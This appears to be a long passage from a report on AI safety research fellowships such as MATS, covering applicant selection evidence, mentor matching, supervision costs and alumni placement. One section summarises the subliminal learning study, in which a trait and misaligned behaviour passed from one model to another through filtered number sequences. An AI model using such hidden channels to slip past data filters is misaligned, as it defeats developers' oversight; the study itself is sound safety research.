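Coding and taste were unrelated among applicants, but among fellows they have a correlation of −0.71. A selector who looked only at fellows might conclude that coding hardly matters, even though ignoring it in admissions would produce a much weaker cohort.

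This does not fully explain CodeSignal's low estimate, because the combined figure of −0.09 is well below even 0.14. If the true figure among fellows were 0.14, a result this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The model also makes coding more important to admission than it was at MATS. In the model, coding scores predict admission with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 at MATS. Giving coding less weight in selection and taste more lowers the AUC to 0.73. A true correlation of 0.50 would then fall only to about 0.36 among fellows, far above anything MATS observed. If coding also matters less to performance, with a true correlation of 0.30, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.07, just outside the confidence interval. The MATS results are therefore hard to reconcile with a strong link between the test and research performance, but a weak or modest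 link remains possible.

Selectors may have produced the slightly negative correlation by overvaluing coding. If taste counts twice as much as coding towards performance in the original model, but selectors still weight them equally, coding has a true correlation of 0.32 with performance among applicants and about −0.13 among fellows. Coding skill still helps everyone who has it, but the correlation turns negative because some strong programmers get in with too little taste. The detailed ratings for cohort 8 fit a similar pattern, since coding scores had a correlation of −0.33 with both safety knowledge and commitment, but only −0.08 with execution. MATS may have accepted good programmers who knew less about the field.

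The correlation of −0.09 could also have more mundane explanations. The analysts recorded a score of zero for anyone caught cheating, so a flagged applicant who got in anyway and did well would pull the correlation down. Mentors may also give strong programmers harder projects or expect more from them. With fewer than 200 fellows, the true correlation could be zero and still produce this result by chance.

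A MATS experiment in summer 2026 seems to offer only weak support for keeping a coding test. MATS advanced 14 applicants because they scored in the top tenth on CodeSignal, although it would otherwise have rejected them. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone at that stage. MATS concluded that the exception had clearly been worthwhile, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. That comparison is poor evidence about coding, because the lowest scorers averaged 0.06 out of 4 on the formula, while the CodeSignal group averaged 2.55, above the average for the whole stage. The experiment also measured only mentors' choices, which CodeSignal was already known to predict.

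MATS still uses some form of coding test. It tells empirical applicants for winter 2027 to expect a three-to-five-hour coding assessment if they advance to the work test, but doesn't name CodeSignal. The autumn test, which allowed applicants to use an AI assistant, was much closer to a fellow's daily work than a general programming exercise, so it might predict performance better, though no results are available yet.

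Selectors should still check whether applicants can program, because MATS admitted few people with poor scores and its data can't show how such applicants would have done on an experimental project. However, the data are evidence against preferring an applicant with 580 points to one with 500.

### Research records and the rest of the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined several kinds of information to predict mentor ratings. In cohort 7, coding scores, education and the skills listed in applications together explained 8% of the variance in those ratings. For cohorts 8 and 9, the analysis added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, these measures explained 34% of the variance in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9.

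Even these modest figures are too high, because the analysts fitted up to nine predictors to groups of only 55 to 67 fellows, and in groups that small some predictors will match the ratings by luck. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variance in ratings among 57 fellows, slightly more than the real predictors explained in cohort 7. A standard correction for the number of predictors reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

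Most of the predictive power seems to come from people reading applications carefully. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewers' scores explained 16% of the variance in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. Counts of skills that a language model had sorted by level of expertise explained 5% and 6%. MATS acknowledges that this comparison was unfair to its new process, which also grades research and technical ability. Nobody had applied the full set of new grades to the older applications, so it is unclear whether the language models do as well as the reviewers they replaced.

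MATS considers publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts. It was also the strongest predictor of whether fellows in cohorts 8 and 9 published afterwards, according to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. The models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but one used only 21 fellows, and the analysts again tested each model on the people they had fitted it to. Selecting people who have already published should raise a programme's publication count, but a fellowship that aims to turn engineers into researchers would then admit fewer of the engineers it is meant to train.

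MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%, even though the two groups had almost the same average score. Mentors evidently saw something in the returning applicants that the scoring formula did not capture. Some had probably improved since their last attempt, and weaker candidates may have given up. The figures therefore do not mean that a rejected applicant should expect better odds next time.

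### References

The most helpful referees were from AI safety organisations. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of those without one. The lowest rate, 4.4%, was for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. Many experienced engineers would be in this group, including the engineer in Leeds if she named her manager at the payments company.

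The type of referee is a weaker predictor of how fellows perform. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9. Those with a referee from a safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others, but having such a referee did not improve predictions once the analysts accounted for reviewers' scores. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning were rated half a point lower than those without, although applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked the following summer. Neither difference should affect admission decisions, because the groups are small and include only successful applicants.

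These analyses looked at where referees worked, not what they wrote. A detailed account of how an applicant handled a failed experiment could be very informative, whoever wrote it. Selectors who treat a familiar referee as evidence of ability will reward applicants for already knowing people in the field.

### Work tests and interviews

In summer 2026, many empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the test, about the same as the formula's AUC for the same 393 people.

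Test scores and formula scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test seems to measure something that the application does not. Two unrelated predictors can be more useful together than either is alone, but adding the test will only help programmes choose better researchers if it predicts research performance. MATS could not check this because it had no performance ratings for this cohort when it did the analysis.

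Cheating is a problem for such tests. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and they averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the average for honest applicants in the top group. Selecting on scores alone would have admitted some of them. Supervising the test would help, as would a few minutes of live questions about the applicant's answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream in the same cohort and designed its five-hour research engineering test independently of MATS's formula. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between formula scores and test results for the 87 people who completed the test. CodeSignal scores had a slightly higher correlation, at +0.15. Both confidence intervals include zero, and all test-takers had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction could again be hiding a relationship.

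The two companies clearly took the test seriously, since the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 points and the 80 they rejected after the test averaged 22.2. A long test that resembles the job is probably the best evidence a selector can get without working with someone, because the applicant has to plan, write code and interpret results in one sitting. This argument rests on plausibility, because nobody has yet published a comparison of these scores with the fellows' later work.

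There is even less evidence about interviews. ERA, a research fellowship then run by the Existential Risk Alliance, interviewed 80 applicants in an early round and asked everyone in the same subject area the same questions. People with better applications tended to do somewhat better in the interviews, but the order of candidates still changed considerably. ERA took this as a reason to keep the interviews. The changes could have reflected either insight or noise, and ERA did not report whether the people who moved up the list became better researchers than those who moved down.

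Adding up several weak signals predicted which applicants streams would rank no better than the formula did. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures put each applicant above the median, and this count had an AUC of 0.68 across all 791 applicants. Streams ranked 67% of the applicants who were above the median on all five measures and 9% of those who were above it on none, but only 24 applicants were above it on all five.

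### Why mentor ratings are a weak yardstick

A test may fail to predict a rating because the rating is flawed. Mentors gave each fellow four marks, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these marks. A fellow with a high mark for execution usually had high marks for safety knowledge and commitment too.

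MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every mark. Some fellows may also be good at all four things, which would produce similar marks. Either way, a programme can't use the marks to tell which skill a selection test predicts.

The ratings also depend on the mentor and the project. One mentor's 7 may be another's 8, and a fellow with an easy project may look better than one who made sensible decisions on a hard one. Mentors chose their own fellows, so they may be reluctant to admit they chose badly. If half of the variance in ratings came from differences like these, even perfect knowledge of each fellow's ability could explain only the other half. An application that explained 20% of the variance would then capture 40% of what anyone could predict. MATS does not report how often two mentors would agree about the same person, so the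 limit is unknown.

Other measures of success give different results. Reviewers also graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentor ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The grades were almost unrelated to later publications. Plan grades, mentor ratings and publications may reflect different achievements, or they may be too noisy to show what those achievements have in common.

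MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in cohorts 6 to 9, although MATS added a partial central review in cohort 9. MATS suggests that the quality of applicants limits what any selection process can achieve. But mentors who compare fellows with the rest of their cohort would give similar ratings even if every fellow improved, so flat ratings are poor evidence on whether selection has improved.

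MATS previously asked mentors a better kind of question, about what fellows could achieve within a year. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 77% of fellows could produce a paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team and 16% could found a new organisation. Mentors can be too generous here as well, but the programme can check a year later who did these things. Mentors who learn that most of their predictions were wrong also have a reason to make the next ones more carefully.

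### What to keep, drop and test

Selectors should keep a low minimum score, because the formula is most reliable at the bottom of the range. Language models can help apply this minimum, as they are more useful for removing weak applications than for choosing fellows. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams almost never ranked applicants a model had flagged for rejection, but they ranked only about 3% of those it had recommended. Above the minimum, a person should read each applicant's research record, and finalists should do a task that resembles the work.

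ERA suggests having one person mark every applicant's answer to the same question, because a marker who reads whole applications may let a good first answer influence the marks for the rest. This means waiting until the deadline, so it doesn't suit rolling review unless the programme marks applications in batches.

Small differences in score should no longer decide who gets in. The engineer in Leeds scored 2.21, and would have scored 2.36 if a model had rated her project directly relevant instead of adjacent. Nothing in the evidence suggests that mentors could tell applicants with those two scores apart after three months. CodeSignal scores should count only as a check on basic competence. MATS also recommends cutting the research-taste test from two parts to one, since the parts largely duplicate each other. That would save hundreds of applicants some time with little downside.

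A programme could evaluate the coding test more fairly by giving it to every applicant for one or two cohorts and hiding the scores from everyone involved in selection. Strong programmers would still have an advantage through their CVs, but weak scores would no longer keep people out, so the fellows would vary more in coding ability. The programme could get similar evidence about the formula by reserving five or ten places for people who do well on a work test but badly on the formula.

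Such a trial also needs better ratings. A second researcher who hasn't met the fellows could grade their code and final reports without seeing their application scores. The trial would need about 194 fellows, or two cohorts the size of MATS's in summer 2026, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. Smaller programmes could pool their results if they used the same test. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, argues that useful studies of past cohorts could be cheap and need not slow anyone down. The cheapest such study of selection would be to pay reviewers to grade old work samples from fellows whose career outcomes are already known, without telling the reviewers the outcomes.

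## Matching, supervision and the supply of mentors

After choosing its fellows, a programme must decide who works with whom and on what question. A poor match uses up much of a short placement. A fellow who abandons a project after five weeks of a 12-week programme has lost over 40% of the time. Anthropic, MATS and LASR Labs each match people differently, and the method affects who loses most when a match goes wrong.

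### Pitches, streams and teams

Anthropic admits fellows before settling their projects. It says its mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose a project and shape it with the mentor. For the first cohort, Anthropic scheduled this process for March 2025, with work due to start mid-month.

Anthropic also runs a pitch session for the MATS "megastream", a large group of mentors from several organisations who share one application. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start of the programme. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. They receive their projects from week two, and the researcher who pitched each project becomes its primary mentor.

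Fellows bear most of the risk under this method, because they accept a place without knowing their project or mentor. The trial week limits this risk, since a fellow can discover in two days that the necessary data do not exist or that the model is too weak for the task. If she has not run anything by the end of the week, the project is probably too vague or too big. Constellation reverses the order for Astra's empirical stream, pairing fellows with mentors before the host organisation pitches projects to them. A fellow who likes none of the projects then has fewer people to turn to.

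In most other MATS streams, applicants choose a research agenda and its mentors, then agree on the exact project after arriving. Applicants and streams rank each other. *Stream–applicant matching*, one of MATS's unsigned analyses of summer 2026 admissions, covers 108 people who accepted offers. Forty (37%) joined their first-choice stream, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. Among the 90 whose stream was on their list, 73% got one of their top three. The analysis did not compare these preferences with how well fellows and mentors later worked together.

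Mentors bear more of the risk of a bad match here because they choose the fellows themselves and work with them for 12 weeks. The fellow also has no other project to switch to. One fellow in winter 2023–24 realised too late that a mentor wanted only to write code, not to discuss the wider purpose of the work. Applicants can avoid some of these mismatches by reading about how each mentor works. MATS says the mentors in one cybersecurity stream set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. The mentor of an AI control stream proposes several projects but also considers fellows' own ideas. A mentor and fellow who have not agreed on a question by week three should ask for help.

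LASR Labs builds teams around projects. In "week 0", participants learn about a handful of proposed projects, criticise them and say which they prefer. Staff then form teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and every team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The whole team suffers if the project is poor or its members clash. An early sign of trouble is one person doing nearly all the coding while the others read papers.

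| | Anthropic | MATS streams | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fellow chooses | A pitched project | A stream and its mentors | Preferred projects |
| Who bears most of the risk | The fellow | The mentor and the fellow | The whole team |
| Early sign of a poor match | Nothing runs after the trial week | No agreed question by week three | One person does most of the work |

Other programmes could easily copy the trial week. It would make up for the time it takes by sparing one fellow in five from five weeks on a poorly matched project, even if it were wasted for everyone who would have matched well anyway. It is rarely a complete waste, since fellows often end up on a project they tried.

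### A fellow's 12 weeks

Suppose the engineer in Leeds gets a place at MATS. Her mentor suggests she test whether training a model on honest answers makes it lie less or only refuse to answer more often.

She spends the first two weeks scoping the project. Her first plan covers three models and five kinds of lie, but her mentor persuades her to start with one of each. She also writes down which result would make her give up the idea, since this will be harder to decide after a month of work.

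Her first experiment, in week three, is deliberately crude. She trains a small model once, asks it 200 questions and reads 50 of the answers herself. She finds that her grading model has counted "I'm not certain, but probably Paris" as a refusal. Had she spent these weeks building reliable tools for hundreds of runs, as an experienced engineer may be tempted to do, she would have automated a faulty measurement.

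The fellow meets her mentor for at least an hour every week. She brings one graph, her explanation of it and a decision she can't make alone. Her mentor points out that the honest answers are longer than the control texts, so length might explain the difference. In the AI control stream, the mentor spends this hour going through the fellow's research log and also finds daily Slack updates useful.

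In her weekly meeting with a research manager, the fellow discusses whether her project is making progress. She might mention that she has waited four days for access to processors, or that she doesn't understand her mentor's last suggestion and feels awkward asking again.

Around week six, the engineer submits a research plan. In winter 2023–24, former MATS fellows marked these plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for the risk that motivated the work, 40 for the explanation of how it would reduce that risk and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median score was 76. The plan is most useful to the engineer as a reason to reconsider the work while half the programme remains.

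In weeks seven to nine she runs the full experiment, with repeated training runs and controls. She starts writing in week nine, before the last results are in, because drafting often reveals a missing control. She finishes the paper in week eleven and presents a poster in week twelve. At MATS, reviewers assess both milestones without knowing whose work they are reading, and their assessments help determine who gets an extension.

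LASR's teams have to choose a project in a week and submit a paper 12 weeks later, so they have less time to change direction than Anthropic's fellows, who have about five more weeks. The extra time is enough to repeat a failed experiment or test a result on a second model.

### From pitch to paper: subliminal learning

The subliminal learning project came from Anthropic's first cohort of fellows. Anthropic promised them project ideas, weekly research meetings and discussions with mentors over Slack. Matching took place in March 2025, and the paper appeared in July, well within the six-month term. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were joint first authors. Co-authors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, both of whom mentor fellows. In this field, first authors usually do most of the experiments and writing, while senior authors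 advise on the direction.

The basic experiment, in which a preference for owls passed from one model to another through sequences of numbers, suits a fellowship because it is small. A pair of fellows could try a rough version within days and drop the idea if the preference didn't transfer.

A surprising result like this needs many checks. Researchers filtered the data to test whether the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, and the effect persisted. It disappeared when they used two different base models to test whether any model would pick up the preference. This suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one base model rather than a message about owls.

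The project matters for safety because misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, and developers often train one model on another's output and rely on filters to remove anything harmful. Anthropic's summary lists these results but not the order in which the fellows obtained them. Still, a mentor can pitch the owl experiment in two minutes, while the checks that make it convincing take months.

### Mentors and research managers

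The mentor judges the research, while the research manager handles other problems that stop projects from finishing, such as unrealistic schedules, missing equipment and disagreements between fellows.

MATS reached this division by trial and error. It used to offer optional meetings about planning, productivity and careers. The staff who ran them rarely spoke to mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could see different staff, so nobody noticed when both fellows had the same problem.

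In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute it needed and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez, who received a written summary. Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the arrangement to most of its other mentors.

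Research managers help partly because fellows may hide their difficulties from their mentors, whose opinions affect whether a fellow gets an extension and sometimes a grant. A research manager can raise these problems without the fellow having to complain. After a research manager passed on what fellows thought of group meetings, one mentor replaced them with individual ones.

Fellows may also become guarded with a research manager who reports to their mentor every week. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, and it employed a separate community manager for personal conflicts and mental health. Programmes with a similar system should tell fellows in the first week what the mentor will see.

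### What research management was worth in 2023–24

MATS surveyed fellows and mentors after its winter 2023–24 programme, which had 63 fellows and a ten-week research phase. It asked how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours they had gained from it and how large a grant they would have accepted instead.

| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 56 | About 15 |
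| Equivalent grant, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained, median | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 21 | 8.9 |

The number of mentors who answered is estimated by dividing the total value they reported, $88,000, by the average. The programme had at least 20 mentors, so several did not answer this question, and some did not have a research manager.

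The averages are about twice the medians because a few people benefited far more than the rest. The typical mentor gained only four hours in ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. The typical fellow's answers are hard to reconcile, because ten hours are 2.5% of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week, yet the same people said they had accomplished 10% more. Better decisions could explain the difference, since a fellow who drops a hopeless experiment accomplishes more without working longer. The answers may also be rough guesses.

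Together, fellows and mentors valued research management at about $184,000. That would pay nine people with salaries of $100,000 a year for ten weeks, so the service was probably worth its cost if the answers are roughly right. But respondents did not have to give up any money, and MATS, which ran the survey, also decided who received extensions and who could mentor again.

Answers about what would have happened without research managers are more persuasive. Mentors who responded agreed they could have provided some of the same help, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support. However, two-fifths of mentors with a research manager suggested the manager could have more research experience, and one experienced researcher working alone did not need help staying on track.

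MATS has kept and expanded its research management system. It says research managers now meet most fellows and mentors weekly. In January 2026, MATS reported that fellows in its latest cohort had rated their experience at 9.4 out of 10. The winter 2023–24 fellows had averaged 9.2 when asked how likely they were to recommend the programme. The questions differ, and neither score isolates the effect of research management, so the later ratings do not confirm the earlier estimates of money and hours.

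### How MATS chooses mentors

Many more people want to mentor than MATS can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. There is therefore a shortage of people who can guide someone's first research project well, and of money to support the fellows they would take.

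To choose among the 87 mentor applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited roughly 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety non-profits, frontier laboratories, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields the adviser knew, and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. The median applicant received four ratings.

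MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average score of 7 or more. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7, to widen the range of research and to offset any bias among the advisers. Applicants described their previous mentoring on the application form. For returning mentors, MATS also used ratings from past fellows and research managers to help decide how many fellows each received.

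MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control, but only 7 of 24 in interpretability. Interpretability had dominated the winter 2023–24 cohort, and MATS said afterwards that it wanted to reduce the field's share. A good interpretability researcher could therefore lose a place to someone with a lower rating in a less crowded field. This is reasonable if MATS wants to back several approaches in case one fails.

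MATS calls the system a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows. At first it kept the advisers' names private so that they could be frank. A reader objected that summary statistics about unnamed people gave outsiders nothing to check, and MATS later named 10 of the 12. Several of them, including Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, also mentor for MATS. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any ratings they gave themselves. Even so, a small group of senior researchers has a lot of influence over who trains newcomers. MATS could easily test the process by checking whether mentors whom advisers rated highly later got high ratings from their fellows.

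Some mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS could not add enough replacements in time, so the cohort had 77 fellows instead of 80. Programmes should confirm a few reserve mentors before they make offers to applicants.

### The cost in research time

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. If mentors spend two hours a week on each fellow for 12 weeks, the total is

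120 × 2 × 12 = 2,880 hours

or about 29 hours per mentor. A researcher who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year would take a year and a half to work that many hours. Two hours was the median in winter 2023–24, according to fellows, but the average was three because some mentors gave much more. The table also includes one hour, the minimum that MATS tells fellows to expect, and five hours, which might include reading drafts and answering messages.

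| Hours per fellow per week | Total hours | Years of one researcher's time | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 0.75 | $216,000 |
| 2 | 2,880 | 1.5 | $432,000 |
| 3 | 4,320 | 2.25 | $648,000 |
| 5 | 7,200 | 3.75 | $1,080,000 |

The cost may be higher than $150 an hour. Mentors who gained time from research management in 2023–24 valued it at an average of $690 an hour. At that rate, two hours a week per fellow would cost almost $2 million, or $16,560 per fellow, which is more than the $15,000 stipend MATS offered for summer 2026. The $690 rate is probably too high, because the mentors were also valuing benefits other than time. Group meetings would lower the cost, since one hour can serve several fellows.

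In return, the fellows work 57,600 hours, or 20 for every hour of mentoring. The research alone justifies the mentoring if an hour of a fellow's work is worth at least a twentieth of an hour of the mentor's. In winter 2023–24, however, far fewer mentors than expected said the programme had advanced their own research agenda. MATS thought that first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks. Whether mentoring is a good use of senior researchers' time therefore depends partly on what fellows do after they leave.

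The burden is also uneven. Nanda planned to take about eight fellows in summer 2026. At two hours a week each, they would take up about 16 hours of his week unless he met them in groups. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said an additional fellow would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows.

New fellowships often recruit the same mentors, so they add less supervision than might be expected from their number. Joe Benton is on Constellation's list of Astra mentors and Anthropic's list of potential mentors, and he takes part in Astra through Anthropic's fellowship. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentors for Astra and belongs to the megastream at MATS. Some MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme.

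Training more mentors may be the best way to increase supply. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS. Mentors estimated that taking part had improved their mentoring by 18% on average. One thought it had saved three to six months of learning to supervise, and expected to take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. A programme that uses only its most experienced mentors protects its current fellows but won't have enough mentors later. Giving new mentors one fellow each, with an experienced colleague as co-mentor, would limit the risk to fellows.

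### How supervision fails

Some mentors are rarely available. One remote fellow in winter 2023–24 met their mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and spent most of that time reporting progress. They did most of the project alone or with other people's help. Meetings that never change what the fellow does next are as worrying as cancelled ones. A research manager should raise the problem after two such weeks, while a co-mentor can still take over. Some fellows like being left alone, so the manager should ask before stepping in.

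Projects are often too big. Mentors are used to planning years of work, and a newcomer may not dare to say that an idea won't fit into 12 weeks. If a fellow has no result by week four, not even a disappointing one, the mentor should cut the project to a single question that one experiment could answer. The rest can wait for the extension. Adding a second fellow at that point rarely helps, because the first has to stop working to explain the project.

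Experienced engineers are especially likely to become spare labour for their mentors because they are useful from the first day. A mentor with a backlog can keep a good programmer busy for 12 weeks with experiments that someone else designed. The fellow may enjoy it and get a warm reference, yet leave without the research taste that employers want. One way to check is to ask the fellow what she would do next if the current experiment failed. If she doesn't know, her mentor should give her a part of the project in which she makes the decisions, and they should agree on authorship early. A stream in which mentors set the topic can still teach fellows a lot if they have real freedom in how they approach it.

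The pressure to publish also gives fellows good reason to choose safe topics that will produce a paper on time. At the end of winter 2023–24, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. One MATS mentor who toured a more recent poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, and chose fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Doing so is risky for fellows who need work to show employers. For most of them, a better remedy is to agree at the start that a well-documented negative result counts as success. Mentors should be concerned when a fellow drops a control because it might spoil the result, or runs extra experiments that can only make the paper look better.

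### Working alone or in a team

LASR Labs argues that three or four people working full-time can bring more rigour to a question, and that they hold each other to account. It also reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. That is impressive for newcomers with 13 weeks, but LASR selects its participants and supervisors carefully, and the same people might have done as well alone. The number of papers was also small, only six if the three that LASR counts at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 were the accepted half.

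Supervising fellows in teams takes less of mentors' time. If MATS put its 120 fellows into 30 teams of four and gave each team two hours of supervision a week, the total over 12 weeks would fall from 2,880 hours to 720. Fellows also learn from each other. A newcomer stuck on an error can ask a teammate the same day instead of waiting for the next meeting. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others named their peers.

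Individual projects give each fellow more practice at making decisions than team projects do. On a team, the engineer in Leeds could easily become the programmer and leave with a good paper but the same weaknesses she arrived with. Employers would also find it harder to tell which ideas were hers. Teams can reduce both problems by taking turns to propose the next experiment and by stating in the paper who did what.

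Many MATS fellows have something in between. MATS reports that in winter 2024–25, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. Fellows in the same stream can share code and attend one another's meetings while each pursues a separate question. An engineer who has never done research may learn most from joining a team first, since she can watch how others choose and discard ideas. If she already has a joint paper from a part-time programme such as SPAR, she and future employers will learn more about her abilities from a project of her own.

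## Routes into full-time work and the outcomes programmes report

When a fellowship ends, the host may hire the fellow, her mentor may recommend her to another employer, or the programme may pay for more months of research. Other fellows start organisations, begin doctorates or go back to engineering. Several programmes advertise that 80% to 90% of their alumni work in AI safety, but they differ in which alumni they count and when.

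### Where fellows go

The shortest route into full-time work is conversion, in which the host hires the fellow full-time. Anthropic looks for applicants interested in working there permanently, but it doesn't guarantee offers. Even a fellow who does good work can't be hired if the team has no opening, so one who hopes to stay would benefit from asking her mentor by the halfway point whether the team expects to hire.

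If the mentor's company doesn't hire the fellow, the mentor can still recommend her elsewhere. MATS says people in its Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a mentor's reference and 13 individual support from staff. Skills were the most common single answer, although the unsigned analysis of the survey says that connections and CVs dominated the list. Alumni could evidently give several answers, and CVs, connections and references together were named 75 times.

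Many fellows do an extension before they look for a job. At MATS, the extension starts about two weeks after the main programme. About 75% of all MATS fellows continue into it, and roughly 80% of those who apply are accepted. If both figures describe the same cohorts and everyone accepted takes the place, about 94 in every 100 fellows apply and 19 are turned down, so very few choose to leave after 12 weeks. Pivotal offers up to six more months of funding, mentorship and office space for strong projects, and accepted about 90% of applicants from its last cohort.

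Some fellows start an organisation. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Pivotal names three organisations founded by its alumni, and Constellation helps Astra fellows who become founders with hiring, fundraising and business operations. Successful founders also create jobs for later fellows. Founding an organisation is risky for someone new to research, because they have to raise money and manage people while still learning to choose research questions.

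Others begin a doctorate. Pivotal's alumni have gone to Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Switzerland and the Max Planck institutes. A doctorate gives researchers years to develop their own questions, but an engineer who has already given up a salary may not be able to afford one.

Going back to engineering can be sensible for a fellow who finds that she dislikes research, and she may still use what she learned to make her next employer's systems safer. The ARENA bootcamp says that losing confidence in safety as a career is as useful an outcome for a participant as gaining it. A programme that advertises its placement rate has less reason to tell fellows that deciding against a safety career can be a good outcome.

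### What placement staff do

Constellation has a "talent mobilization" team for this work. Its job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* lists the duties as helping people understand their options, introducing them to employers and coordinating the hand-over. The roles these people move into may be full-time, contract, advisory or tied to one project. *Talent Mobilization Program Lead* describes a more senior job, which includes tracking hiring trends, leadership changes and gaps in the field, and advising people on difficult career moves.

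This knowledge is hard for a newcomer to get alone. Suppose the engineer in Leeds has finished a project on honesty training and wants to work on evaluations. A placement manager might know that one team has money but nobody free to supervise, that another will open a post in two months, and that a third needs someone who can maintain a large codebase. The manager could then send the third team a short account of her project and her mentor's opinion of it, so that the team would know why she was worth interviewing.

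Research managers also help fellows find jobs. Constellation's *Research Program Manager* role includes helping to place the fellows the manager has supervised. A research manager has met the fellow every week and can describe how the fellow reacted when an experiment failed, while placement staff know more employers. A programme needs both kinds of knowledge, and a small one could have one person do both jobs.

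Constellation expects to pay a placement manager $130,000 to $200,000 a year. The stipend and compute for one empirical Astra fellow come to as much as $117,000, so the same money would fund one or two more fellows. If about 80% of fellows find safety jobs, the manager would have to produce roughly one extra placement a year to match that. This seems achievable in a cohort of dozens if the manager focuses on fellows who would otherwise struggle, since the strongest probably get offers without help.

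### The MATS Residency

Researchers who are ready for a safety job but have no suitable one to go to can apply to the new MATS Residency. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Residency's three tracks.

| Track | Whom it suits | Length | Main form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Experienced people moving into AI safety from another field or changing direction within it | 6 to 24 months | A Placement Desk that tracks openings and provides referral letters |
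| Anchor | Independent researchers who want a long-term staff post | 1 to 2 years | A review at 12 months to guide the second year |
| Incubation | Founders of a new research agenda or organisation | 6 to 24 months | A funding workshop after the first block of work |

Residents work in blocks, usually of 12 weeks. At the end of each block, according to MATS, they submit their results and their plan for the next one to a panel of staff and advisers. Incubation applicants must state in advance what would make them stop or change course. If a new organisation fails, MATS helps the founders close it in an orderly way. All residents get four to eight weeks of light support after they finish.

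The MATS announcement lists "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" among the people the Bridge track is for. It doesn't give a reason for the delay, but there are several possibilities. A lab team may want to hire someone but be waiting for approval to add a post. Foreign researchers may be waiting for a visa. Someone who has left a competitor may have agreed not to join another lab for several months. These people need an income and useful work until a particular date, and a few 12-week blocks would suit them better than a permanent job they plan to leave.

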